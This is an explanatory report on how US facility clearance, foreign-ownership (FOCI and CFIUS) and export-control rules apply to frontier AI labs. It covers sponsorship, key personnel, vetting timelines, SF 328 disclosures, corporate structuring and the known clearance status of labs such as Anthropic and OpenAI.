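# Facility clearances, foreign-ownership rules and export controls for AI labs

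## The three sets of rules and what triggers each

Companies that do secret work for the United States government must follow industrial security rules, which govern who may see what, and rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which govern how much power foreigners may hold over them. Export controls are a separate body of law that restricts which technology any company, government contractor or not, may pass to foreign customers and employees. Arms makers, chip firms and research universities have dealt with one or more of these sets of rules for decades. The rules are newer to frontier labs, the developers of the most capable AI models.

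Several developments brought AI labs under these rules. Anthropic's Claude models have been on classified systems since 2024 through partnerships with defence contractors, according to the company's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a suit against the Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense). In early 2026 OpenAI also made a deal to deploy models in classified environments, which it describes in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. Sovereign wealth funds, including Abu Dhabi's MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority, have bought stakes in leading labs. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, but lifted the order 18 days later, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

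A lab can come under one of these regimes and stay clear of the others, because a different event sets off each.

### Industrial security: access to classified information

Executive Order 12829, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 6 January 1993, created the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), under which private companies may hold and use classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)*, the programme's directive to government agencies, is still based on that order. Companies work day to day from 32 CFR Part 117, the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which practitioners call the NISPOM rule.

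Classified information is information that an authorised official has marked for protection because its disclosure could harm national security. Executive Order 13526 sets three levels by expected harm: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Some material carries further restrictions. The best known apply to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which concerns intelligence sources and methods, and to special access programmes, which limit access to particularly sensitive projects.

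Only government officials with written authority can make the original decision to classify information. Contractors only carry existing markings over into the documents they produce. A lab's own research therefore does not become classified just because it is dangerous; Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. Restricted Data is the exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it to include "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. The definition depends on subject matter, regardless of who wrote the data down, and courts have never settled how far it applies to purely private work. A lab that tests whether its model can help design a nuclear weapon has a question for its lawyers even if it has no government contract.

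Access to classified information triggers NISP duties. The Code of Federal Regulations defines access as the "ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", so an engineer who could overhear a classified briefing has access, as does one who reads the file. The duties can start before any contract exists, because the rule also covers a company that needs classified material to write a bid.

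Before anyone at a company can access classified information, the government must grant the company a facility clearance, which is a finding that the legal entity, not a building, is eligible. A company cannot apply for one itself. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a government contracting agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it. Each individual needs a separate personnel clearance. To store classified material on its own premises, the company also needs approval of its safeguards, so a lab can hold a Top Secret facility clearance and have no classified material in its offices.

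Five agencies share responsibility for the programme: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Most companies deal mainly with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon body that grants and oversees clearances for the Defense Department and, by agreement, for many civilian agencies.

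How the parties arrange a contract can determine whether the lab is in the programme. A lab that signs a classified contract as prime contractor needs a clearance even if its subcontractors will handle all the classified information. If a cleared company holds the contract and the lab only supplies a model, the lab may not need one.

### FOCI review: foreign power over a cleared company

Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is a foreign interest's power over a company that could endanger classified information or the performance of classified contracts. Andrew McAllister, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, stresses the risk to contract performance in the firm's *Understanding FOCI Mitigation* (2026). A foreign owner who never sees classified information could still slow down or redirect the work. Influence can also come from foreign parties that hold no shares, such as a lender with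 rights over the company's debt or a customer who supplies most of its revenue.

A FOCI review applies when a company with a foreign tie holds or wants a facility clearance. According to McAllister, this usually happens when a company with foreign money in it first applies for a clearance, or when a foreign buyer approaches a company that already has one. DCSA also conducts this review. If it judges that the foreign party's power over the company is inconsistent with the national interest, it can refuse or end the clearance unless the company accepts a mitigation measure, which is a binding arrangement that limits the foreign party's control. A lab with no classified work has no FOCI review under the NISPOM rule, however many foreign shareholders it has, though the Pentagon has proposed extending FOCI checks to some unclassified contracts.

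That lab may still be subject to review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body chaired by the Treasury. CFIUS reviews foreign acquisitions, and some minority investments, for national-security risk, whether or not the target has ever had access to classified information. A transaction triggers CFIUS review, while FOCI review continues for as long as a company holds a clearance. A foreign purchase of shares in a cleared lab can therefore be subject to both.

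### Export control: release to foreign persons

Export rules can apply without a government contract or classified information, and most of the technology they cover is unclassified. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These cover the defence articles and related technical data listed on the United States Munitions List, as well as services such as training a foreigner to design or repair a listed item.

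The trigger under both is the release of a controlled item to a foreign country or a foreign person. A lab can do this inside its own office, because showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Even a conversation at a whiteboard can be enough. Whether the lab then needs a licence depends on the item and the country.

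The table sets out four situations in which a lab could find itself.

| Situation | Industrial security | FOCI review | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US-owned lab's citizen employees read classified files at a Pentagon site | Yes | Yes, though perhaps with little to disclose | Only if foreign persons receive controlled data |
| A foreign state fund buys shares and a board seat in a lab with no classified work | No | No, but CFIUS may review the purchase | Only if the fund's director receives controlled technology |
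| A lab with no government customers gives controlled source code to an engineer on a work visa | No | No | Yes, as a deemed export |
| A cleared partner runs the lab's model on a classified network that no lab employee can enter | Not for the lab | Not for the lab | Not from that use alone |

The three sets of rules are less separate in practice than on paper. A lab that seeks a clearance always has to disclose its foreign ties, and classified data about a weapon is also technical data under the ITAR, so seeking a clearance tends to trigger the other two sets of rules. Those rules do not trigger the clearance process in the same way. A company can obtain export licences for decades without coming any closer to a clearance.

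### Who counts as foreign

The regimes use different tests for who counts as an insider, which often confuses people. Under the export rules, a "US person" is a citizen, a permanent resident (a green-card holder) or one of certain refugees and asylees protected by an immigration statute against hiring discrimination. Every other individual is a foreign person. A personnel clearance requires US citizenship, so a green-card holder does not qualify.

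A researcher who is a Chinese citizen with a green card counts as domestic under export controls but as foreign under the clearance and foreign-ownership (FOCI) rules. Her employer may give her export-controlled source code without a licence, because she is a US person. She cannot hold a personnel clearance. At most, the government could grant her a limited access authorisation, an exceptional permission for non-citizens who need some classified information in their regular duties. The Code of Federal Regulations caps this authorisation at Secret. The same rule treats anyone who is neither a citizen nor a national of the United States as a "foreign interest", so the lab would have to report her on its FOCI disclosure form if she joined its board.

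A dual US-French citizen is a US person and, as McAllister confirms in the Holland & Knight discussion, is eligible for a clearance, although investigators will look at the foreign ties. A French citizen on a work visa is a foreign person under all three sets of rules.

A company's status can also differ between the rules. A firm incorporated in Delaware is a US person under the export rules even if a foreign shareholder controls it, but CFIUS's definition of "foreign person" includes entities under foreign control. Checking an investor's status under one definition therefore doesn't establish its status under the other.

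The practical danger is in staffing, because confirming that everyone on a team is a US person deals with the deemed-export question for that team but doesn't show who could do its classified work.

### Which labs are known to hold a clearance

There is no public register of cleared companies, and the Code of Federal Regulations forbids contractors to use their facility clearances for advertising or promotion. They may advertise jobs that need a personnel clearance, so job postings are weak evidence that a company is cleared.

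The evidence that Anthropic has a facility clearance is good. In February and March 2026 the President ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Secretary of War designated it a supply chain risk under a procurement power that belongs to none of the three regimes. Anthropic sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) found that DCSA had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The finding relied on a sworn declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, but DCSA belongs to the department Anthropic was suing, which could have corrected the claim. By August, the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) listed the clearance among the undisputed facts. A clearance stays in effect until the company gives it up or the government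 ends it. Anthropic also stated in March, after the designation, that its employees' personnel clearances remained in place.

Use of a model on classified networks is much weaker evidence that its maker holds a clearance. German (2026) reported in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* that Claude reached those networks through a 2024 deal in which Palantir, a defence software company, and Amazon Web Services ran the secure platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot directly see how the department uses the model. An uncleared company could in principle have supplied a model on the same terms. Cloud authorisations are weaker evidence still. The approvals Claude received in June 2025 under FedRAMP, the government's security scheme for cloud services, cover only unclassified and controlled unclassified information.

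Whether OpenAI has a facility clearance is harder to establish. The company has said that employees with US security clearances work alongside government personnel under its Pentagon agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. This statement is about individuals, but it suggests a facility clearance, because under the NISPOM rule a contractor's employees get no classified access until the government has found their company eligible. However, agencies can also grant access directly to people they designate, outside the NISP. No public document comparable to the Anthropic orders seems to exist for OpenAI, so a facility clearance is only a fair guess.

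There is even less public evidence about whether Google, xAI and Meta hold clearances. The Pentagon's AI office awarded Google, xAI and OpenAI agreements similar to Anthropic's, each with a ceiling of $200 million, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's agreement was for scoping uses and eventually designing a prototype, which need not involve classified access, so the awards don't show whether any of the companies is cleared. Meta was not among the four. None of this suggests that Google, xAI or Meta lacks a clearance. The answer may also differ within a large corporate group, because DCSA assesses a parent and its subsidiary separately and the clearance may belong to a little-known subsidiary. The government can also grant a limited clearance for one narrow contract, and it confirms that kind only to the agency that asked for it.

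## Getting a facility clearance: sponsor, company, leadership and staff

### A sponsor with a real need

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance, so a lab first has to find a sponsor whose government work requires the lab to see classified information. If the lab needs classified material to write its bid, the sponsor can apply during the bidding. Otherwise the lab can usually compete without a clearance, and the sponsor applies after the award.

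According to Defense Department slides, after a contract is awarded, the sponsor sends DCSA the statement of work, the agency's written authorisation and a DD Form 254, on which the agency specifies the classified access the contract requires. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide from the job site ClearedJobs.Net, lists DCSA's usual reasons for rejecting these requests. Some are clerical, such as a form that contradicts the request. The more serious reason for an AI lab is that the contract doesn't need classified access.

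A lab could easily apply for a facility clearance without being eligible, because government work can be sensitive without being classified. A contract doesn't justify a clearance just because it requires background checks on the lab's engineers or lets them onto a military base, and DCSA discontinues applications made on those grounds. A lab whose only federal customer uses its chatbot for unclassified paperwork therefore can't get a clearance, however dangerous its models might be in the wrong hands.

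A cleared partner may be an AI lab's most realistic sponsor. A prime contractor that wants to use an uncleared company as a subcontractor on classified work must ask DCSA to start that company's clearance. A defence firm that already hosts a lab's model could therefore sponsor the lab once the lab's own engineers need to see classified material.

DCSA can end a clearance when a company no longer has classified work, so a lab with only one classified customer could lose its clearance if that contract ends.

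### The application

The lab's deadlines are counted in calendar days from when DCSA accepts the sponsorship. By day 20 the lab must upload its corporate documents and forms. By day 45 it must submit its leaders' fingerprints and requests for their background investigations. It cannot file those requests until DCSA has reviewed the documents and forms, so Jones advises calling the agency if the lab has heard nothing by about day 30.

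The lab's documents have to show who controls it. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's primer for start-ups, recommends putting the bylaws, certificate of incorporation and shareholders' agreements in order before the sponsor files, because late papers can lead to rejection. The lab also needs a supplier identification number (a CAGE code), a list of key management personnel, a chart of its owners, the SF 328 form on foreign interests and a signed security agreement with the Defense Department.

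Jones reports from DCSA's December 2025 newsletter that the agency returns 67% of the roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages it handles each year because something is missing or incomplete. Many companies send a chart of their staff when DCSA wants a chart of the companies above them, up to whoever controls the ultimate parent. Others give vague answers about foreign contracts on the SF 328, or submit a list of key people that contradicts their governance documents. If a company resubmits a package with the same defects, DCSA discontinues the package, but the sponsorship remains in place.

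Labs with unusual governance should take particular care with the list of key people. For example, Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees can elect directors, so a trustee may belong on the list even if they hold no office in the company.

DCSA charges no fee, so the lab's costs come from complying with the NISPOM rule. The agency won't estimate how long a facility clearance takes. Anthropic's 18 months of vetting seems to be the only public figure for a frontier lab. DCSA can grant an interim clearance while investigations continue, at its sole discretion. To qualify, according to Jones's account of the agency's 2021 handbook, a company must have no unmitigated foreign ownership, its leaders must already hold interim clearances, and it must have completed an orientation. A lab with a large foreign investor would probably have to wait for the final decision.

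DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to K4i's *GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program*, which summarizes an April 2026 report by Congress's audit office. The number of companies is probably lower, because one company can have several cleared sites. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA issued 1,132 facility clearances and had 247 applications pending, Jones reports, citing the agency's budget documents.

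### Key management personnel and exclusion

Every cleared company must appoint three officials, and each must hold a personnel clearance at the same level as the company's. eCFR's *Procedures*, the online text of a section of the NISPOM rule, sets out their duties. The senior management official, who in most companies is the chief executive, is accountable for the company's management and operations and cannot delegate that accountability. This official must also stay fully informed about the classified work. The facility security officer supervises security measures, and the insider threat program senior official runs the programme for detecting employees who might misuse their access. One employee can hold more than one of these posts.

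Besides these three, the list of key management personnel includes anyone with a majority stake and anyone with direct or indirect authority to influence the company's management or its classified work. Jones points out that a silent investor with a board veto qualifies. The company proposes the list, but DCSA decides who on it needs a clearance and whom the board may exclude instead.

To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution in wording the rule prescribes and sends DCSA a copy. The board must declare that the person will not need or have access to classified information, and that the person's position doesn't allow them to "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices" in classified contracts. The first condition is fairly easy to arrange, but the second can be hard to declare truthfully about someone with real power over the company.

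A narrower resolution excludes someone only from information classified above their own clearance, so a director with a Secret clearance can serve on the board of a company with a Top Secret clearance.

### A nine-member board

Suppose a lab is applying for a Top Secret facility clearance. Its board has nine members: the chief executive, six other US citizens who accept vetting (including the chair), a French citizen, and a US citizen who refuses vetting. The security officer and the insider-threat official are employees without board seats, so the lab's list of key management personnel has eleven names.

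| Person | Needs a clearance? | Can the board exclude them? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, as senior management official | Yes, at Top Secret | No |
| Security officer and insider-threat official | Yes, at Top Secret | No |
| Chair | If DCSA requires it, which is likely given a chair's influence | Only if DCSA agrees |
| Five other willing US directors | If DCSA requires it | Only if DCSA agrees |
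| French director | Not eligible | Only if DCSA agrees |
| US director who refuses vetting | If DCSA requires it | Only if DCSA agrees |

As few as three people might need clearances, or as many as ten, which is everyone on the list except the French director.

The lab's only practical option is to exclude the French director from access to classified information, because the limited access authorisation for non-citizens does not cover Top Secret information. DCSA may accept his exclusion if he merely brings business experience. If he represents a foreign shareholder with veto rights, the board could struggle to declare that he has no power over classified work, and the lab would probably need a measure to limit that shareholder's control.

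Nobody can force a director to apply for a clearance, even if she is eligible to. If she refuses vetting and DCSA allows it, the board excludes her from access to classified information. If DCSA decides that her position requires a clearance, she has to accept vetting or give up the position.

Once excluded, neither director may receive classified information from the company in any form. They would have to leave the room when cleared directors discuss it, and the company would have to keep it out of their board papers. They also shouldn't hold posts that give them power over the classified work, such as chair of a committee that supervises it. They can still vote on ordinary business, such as the annual budget or the release of a new model.

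The rule does not list the votes that an excluded director must skip. A vote to renew a classified contract is a difficult case, so a careful board would leave it to cleared directors or ask DCSA first.

Clearing as few people as possible is quick, but it weakens the board's oversight. If only the chief executive and the chair of a nine-member board have clearances, the other seven directors must rely on those two for information about the classified work. A board that expects to supervise how the government uses the company's models would want more cleared members, even if DCSA doesn't require them. DCSA might resist, because a company may request clearances only for the minimum number of people its work requires.

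The lab must report any later change to the list. If a cleared lab hires a new chief executive, the board can temporarily exclude her while DCSA processes her clearance, as long as an employee cleared to the company's level takes over her security duties. The board can't do this for the security officer or the insider-threat official, because a cleared person must always hold those posts.

### A chief executive who cannot get a clearance

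A temporary exclusion doesn't help if the government refuses to clear the chief executive. The lab could name someone else as senior management official, but that person must actually be accountable for the company's operations. The chief executive would remain on the list of key people, and the board would have to declare that the person who runs the company cannot adversely affect its classified work. DCSA would be unlikely to accept that declaration.

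The lab's main options are then to replace the chief executive, move the classified work to a subsidiary with its own leadership, or let a cleared partner do the work.

If a lab has started classified work under an interim facility clearance and DCSA withdraws a leader's temporary clearance, the lab must remove that person from the post or lose its interim clearance. The leader cannot appeal the withdrawal. If a chief executive loses a final clearance, the company no longer meets a condition of eligibility and DCSA may invalidate its facility clearance. The company then cannot win new classified contracts, although it can continue existing ones if the agency agrees. DCSA invalidated 24 clearances in fiscal 2025 and revoked none, according to Jones.

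Little is public about which technology executives hold clearances. But Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, so under the rule its senior management official should also be cleared to Top Secret.

### Insider-threat programme, storage and reports

A cleared company must have a programme that combines information from departments such as security, cybersecurity and human resources about possible insider threats. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*, guidance for the companies it oversees, lists the minimum requirements. They include training for cleared staff, a yearly self-review and monitoring of user activity on classified computer systems. A group of related companies can run one programme, but each cleared company must separately appoint the official in charge.

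The lab needs further approval before it can keep classified material on its premises. If it also wants to process classified information on its own computers, for example to fine-tune a model on classified data in its own data centre, it must appoint an information system security manager who is cleared to the highest level of information on the system. Many companies avoid these requirements by working only at government or partner sites. Jones reports from the April 2026 audit that roughly 5,000 cleared facilities, 40% of the total, hold no classified material.

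DCSA supervises those facilities remotely through a single centre. In 12 focus groups with its regional staff, participants in every group criticised the centre's work. Supervision of other sites also has gaps. DCSA reaches about 49% of the 9,370 facilities that should have a yearly assessment, and officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for each year that a review is delayed. DCSA recorded 815 security violations by contractors in fiscal 2025, according to GAO.

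Between government reviews, the company must inspect itself at least once a year, and the senior management official must certify the result in writing. DCSA can also arrive unannounced and examine any area under the company's control.

The company must also report certain events as they happen:

- It must tell the FBI about actual or possible espionage, sabotage or terrorism at any of its sites.
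- It must tell DCSA about adverse information on cleared employees, though not rumours, and about suspicious attempts to get information from them.
- It must report any loss or suspected compromise of classified information, and later state what it did to prevent another.
- It must report changes in ownership, leadership or foreign ties. Companies have 30 days to report significant foreign-ownership changes, and a speaker at a March 2026 advisory meeting asked for longer, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026).

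If a cleared employee no longer wants access to classified information, the company must report this to DCSA and give the reason, according to the eCFR. This could be awkward for an AI lab whose staff disagree about military work, because a researcher who leaves a classified project on principle would have that reason on a government record.

### How a person gets a clearance

Before seeing a classified document, an employee must have a favourable eligibility decision, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know the information in it. A Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't entitle an engineer to read every Top Secret file.

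The employer starts an employee's clearance process by checking original proof of US citizenship, such as a passport or birth certificate, and asking the employee to complete the SF 86, a long questionnaire about their life. The security officer may review the form only for completeness and may not share its contents within the company. The government then investigates. Some agencies also require a polygraph test.

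Officials decide the case under the thirteen guidelines of Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). They look at the whole person, including how recent and how serious a problem was, and resolve doubts in favour of national security. Four guidelines are especially relevant to AI lab staff.

- **Foreign influence** covers relatives, friends, property and business interests abroad that could expose someone to pressure. The country matters, so a researcher with parents in China usually faces harder questions than one with parents in Canada.
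- **Foreign preference** covers conduct that favours another country over the United States. Dual citizenship does not disqualify anyone by itself.
- **Drug involvement** includes marijuana, even in states that have legalised it, because federal law still controls it. Past use is often forgivable if the person has stopped, but current use is not.
- **Financial considerations** cover unpaid debts and unexplained wealth. A large payout from start-up shares should not be a problem if the employee can document it.

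Dishonesty on the questionnaire can do more harm than the fact that someone wanted to hide.

A first-time Top Secret clearance for industry staff takes an average of 243 days, and a Secret clearance takes 197, according to figures that DCSA presented after the third quarter of fiscal 2026 and ClearanceJobs reported. In Top Secret cases, starting the file takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126.

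Other published averages are shorter, but they cover only the fastest 90% of cases. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives industry averages of 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* gives government-wide averages of 205 and 92 days. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) argues that the government-wide averages are a poor guide for contractors because they include large numbers of military recruits.

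All of these figures may be imprecise. Auditors found errors in 86% of agencies' data on vetting times, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, another ClearedJobs.Net article. Vetting still takes much longer than the government's goals of 40 days for moderate-risk positions and 75 for high-risk ones.

If a lab's leaders have never held clearances, 45 days of paperwork plus an average Top Secret case take more than nine months, even if DCSA doesn't send any of it back. The lab can shorten this by appointing people who already hold clearances, because agencies generally accept each other's decisions. Jones notes that leaders who last held one more than 24 months ago must start again with a new questionnaire. DCSA can also grant an individual temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, if nothing adverse has come up.

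A lab cannot clear a pool of researchers in advance, because the rule forbids companies from building up a "cache" of cleared employees. A lab can start the process for a new hire before the first day of work, but only after the candidate has accepted a written offer. The job must then begin within 45 days of the government's approval.

The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every several years. It now enrols them in continuous vetting, which automatically checks records such as criminal databases and sends an alert when something changes. ClearanceJobs reports that about 984,000 industry staff are enrolled. Industry representatives complain that DCSA has no reliable deadline for resolving alerts, and that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new programme.

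Non-citizens can get only a limited access authorisation. They qualify only if an agency urgently needs their unusual expertise for a specific contract, no suitable US citizen is readily available, and a senior agency official approves. Those who qualify still cannot see intelligence information, nuclear weapons data, or anything the United States wouldn't release to their home country. A British specialist might qualify for a narrow project, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly wouldn't, even with a green card. Labs that rely heavily on foreign researchers therefore have fewer people available for classified work than their headcount suggests, however they vet those researchers for other purposes.

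### Clearing the company, a subsidiary or neither

A lab can choose which part of its organization holds the clearance, and that choice determines which of its people can see how the government uses its models.

| Choice | Who needs a clearance | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole company | The company, its required officials and staff who need access | Any eligible employee can join the work | DCSA examines the full board and ownership |
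| Clear a subsidiary and exclude the parent | The subsidiary, its own officials and its staff | The parent's leaders may avoid vetting | The parent's engineers cannot see the work |
| Let a cleared partner host the model | The partner and its staff | The lab can start without its own clearance | The lab sees little of how customers use the model |

Clearing the company is the simplest option in theory. Not every employee needs a personnel clearance, and most staff might never notice a difference. The burden falls mainly on the board and investors, whose foreign ties DCSA will examine for as long as the clearance lasts.

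The subsidiary option moves that burden but doesn't remove it. DCSA normally clears a parent company before its subsidiary, and at the same level or higher. But if the subsidiary will perform all the classified work, the agency may exclude the parent, according to the programme's directive as reprinted on CustomsMobile, a federal regulations site. The agency must still consider everything relevant to the risk, so the parent's foreign shareholders remain part of the review. The parent also needs an exclusion resolution like an individual's, declaring that it cannot adversely affect classified work. *Gov Industry Webinar Audio*, a 2016 briefing by DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, describes how officials monitored excluded parents through the highest cleared company below them.

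Universities have faced a similar choice. *How to become a cleared facility* (Fields, 2022), a presentation by university export-control staff and a DCSA specialist, suggested that a university might host its clearance in a separate entity, such as a limited liability company or foundation, as long as the entity was sufficiently independent of the university financially and legally.

Independence is harder for a frontier lab, because the subsidiary would depend on the parent for its main product. The subsidiary could receive a finished model, but it could not tell the parent's researchers about classified failures. It also could not simply request clearances for those researchers, because a company may do so only for its own employees and consultants. The lab would have to move some of its best engineers into the subsidiary or have the subsidiary hire them as consultants. This arrangement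 suits a lab that sells a fairly stable model to classified customers much better than one that wants to improve its model through that work.

Claude first reached classified networks through a partner, under Anthropic's 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services. A lab can start this way without a sponsor and without waiting for DCSA to clear its leaders. But if no lab employee can enter the network, the lab depends on its partner and customer to tell it about errors or misuse, and much of what they know may be classified. Anthropic later obtained its own clearance, so a lab can begin with a partner and add cleared staff when it needs them.

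OpenAI promised more involvement by its own staff in its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. It said it would deploy its models only in the cloud and run its own safety stack, the filters and other protections around a model. The stack includes classifiers, programs that detect prohibited uses, which OpenAI would run and update. It also promised cleared "forward-deployed" engineers, who work alongside the customer, and cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop".

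The researchers are the more unusual part of the arrangement. On a classified network, the conversations that a classifier flags may be classified, so researchers would need clearances to check whether it had flagged the right ones. Including cleared researchers makes OpenAI's claim that it can independently verify its red lines more plausible than it would be with filters alone.

It is less clear how much power the researchers have. The contract language that OpenAI published covers permitted uses but not staffing. OpenAI didn't specify how many people would have clearances, what a researcher could do if officials rejected a concern, or which company would host the models. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted at the time that OpenAI was not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses. OpenAI added in March that any service to the department's intelligence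 agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement. Work for those agencies would probably need staff with access to sensitive compartmented information, which requires a separate decision beyond a Top Secret clearance.

xAI's position depends on how its combination with SpaceX works in law. SpaceX launches classified satellites for the US government and almost certainly holds a facility clearance. If xAI remains a separate subsidiary, that clearance doesn't cover it. xAI would need its own sponsor and its own cleared officials, although a cleared parent would make the process easier, and the two could share security services at a common site if DCSA approved. If xAI's staff become employees of SpaceX itself, the existing clearance covers their employer, and each person needs only a personnel clearance and a need to know. In either case a company that already holds a clearance must report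 changes in its ownership, leadership or foreign ties. No public document seems to settle which company employs the people who do xAI's classified work.

### A few cleared staff among many

Even a lab with a clearance and a sensible structure can know too little about its own classified work. Suppose a cleared researcher sees a model give confident but wrong answers about a foreign weapons system. She can't describe the question or the answer to the uncleared colleagues who trained the model, though they are the most likely to understand the failure. She can't discuss it freely with cleared colleagues either, unless they need to know.

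She also has no authority to remove the classified details and send the rest to her team, because the government decides what is classified. The lab can ask the agency for an unclassified description of the problem, but this may take time and may leave out the detail that matters.

The same barrier affects management, even when everyone acts in good faith. A cleared chief executive might stop a project for a reason she cannot share with most of her board. Uncleared safety staff might approve a new version of the model without knowing that an earlier one had failed in classified use.

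A lab can reduce the problem before it signs a contract. It can include people who understand training among its first cleared staff, not only sales and support engineers. It can also agree with the agency on an unclassified format for reporting faults, with categories such as "wrong answer" or "refused a legitimate request", so that some information reaches the training team quickly. At least one cleared person should have the authority to pause a deployment without explaining the classified reason to uncleared colleagues. Even with these measures, the wider lab would not have a full picture of how the government uses its models, and the lab should take that into account when deciding what to promise the public about its oversight.

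## Disclosing foreign ownership, control or influence

A lab must upload Standard Form 328 (SF 328) by day 20 of its clearance application, declaring its ties to foreign investors, lenders, customers and managers. DCSA uses the answers to judge whether the lab is under FOCI. A cleared company must file the form again when its foreign ties change significantly, so a frontier lab that often raises money could file it more often than a typical defence contractor.

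### The nine questions

The current version of the form became mandatory on 12 May 2025. It has nine questions instead of ten but much more detailed instructions, according to Dechert's *Dealmakers on Notice*, a law firm's briefing. Companies used to learn some of these expectations only from DCSA's follow-up questions. The form itself, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025), requires a yes or no to each of these questions, which appear here in shortened form:

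1. Does any foreign person own, directly or indirectly, 5% or more of any class of the company's shares?
2. Does the company own 10% or more of any foreign business?
3. Does any foreign person sit on the board or hold a management position?
4. Does any foreign person have the power to control who becomes a director or manager, or to control any of the company's decisions?
5. Does the company have any contracts, agreements or arrangements with foreign persons?
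6. Does the company have debts or other obligations to foreign persons?
7. In the last financial year, did one foreign person provide 5% or more of the company's revenue or net income, or did foreign persons together provide 15% or more?
8. Do any of the company's managers hold positions with a foreign person, or act as its consultants or representatives?
9. Could a foreign person influence the company in any other way that would endanger government information or contracts?

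"Foreign person" has the same meaning here as in CFIUS reviews, so it includes US-registered funds that foreigners control.

Answering yes to Question 5 is normal, because the question has no minimum value and an "arrangement" can be oral. Any lab that has overseas customers or sponsors even one employee's visa must answer yes. The lab doesn't have to ask every customer about its nationality, but it must make reasonable efforts to know whom it deals with. It can summarise a large number of foreign ties by country if they have nothing to do with defence or nuclear work and bring in less than 5% of gross income. It must always name the foreign suppliers whose products or services it uses in government contracts. For an AI lab, that could include an overseas company that labels training data for a model the government buys.

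Question 2 affects labs with research offices abroad, because companies often own such offices through local subsidiaries. If a subsidiary does research or writes software for the lab, the lab must also describe that work under question 5.

Question 6 could matter to labs that borrow to build data centres. A loan from a US lender counts if foreigners own or control the lender. The lab has to describe its collateral, any right to convert the debt into shares, and any terms that would let a lender take over its operations. Andrew McAllister of Holland & Knight gives the example of a company that owes $20 million to a foreign company, which might have a right to convert the debt into equity or some power over how the borrower operates.

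Question 8 applies even if the manager is a US citizen. A director who also advises a European company must describe that role, including the share of their time it takes and how often they visit.

The Department of Defense estimates that the form takes 100 minutes on average, which seems far too low for a lab with hundreds of shareholders and overseas customers. For each answer that relies on a supporting document, the company must cite the document's name, date and relevant passage. A company representative certifies the answers in front of a witness. Knowingly making a false statement is a crime, and the company can lose its clearance for giving an incomplete answer.

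### Tracing a stake through share classes and funds

The 5% threshold applies to each class of shares, so an investor can meet it while owning much less than 5% of the company. If a lab's latest funding round created a new class of preferred shares worth 20% of the company, a foreign investor with 1% of the company, all in that class, would hold 5% of the class, and the lab would have to answer yes to question 1. Start-ups usually issue a new series of preferred shares in each round. It is unclear whether each series counts as a separate class for this purpose, so a careful lab would assume that it does.

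Many investors hold their stakes through funds. In a typical venture fund, a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners supply most of the money. If different people own and control an investor, the lab must disclose both the chain of ownership and the chain of control, including every foreign interest of 5% or more.

Suppose a US-run fund holds 10% of a lab, and a Gulf state's sovereign wealth fund supplied 60% of the US fund's money. The Gulf fund indirectly owns 6% of the lab in economic terms. The Department of Defense defines a beneficial owner as someone who can vote the shares or control their sale, so the Gulf fund is not one if the general partner alone makes those decisions. But question 1 also covers indirect ownership, so the lab should probably disclose the 6% and explain that the Gulf fund has no vote. If the Gulf fund controlled the general partner, the US fund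 would itself be a foreign person and its full 10% would count.

If investors from one country, or affiliated investors, together hold 5% or more, the lab must identify each of them, even those with small stakes. For a trust, the lab must name the creator, trustees and beneficiaries and give their citizenship. Anthropic would have to consider this for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees' citizenship is also relevant to question 4, because the trust has the power to elect directors.

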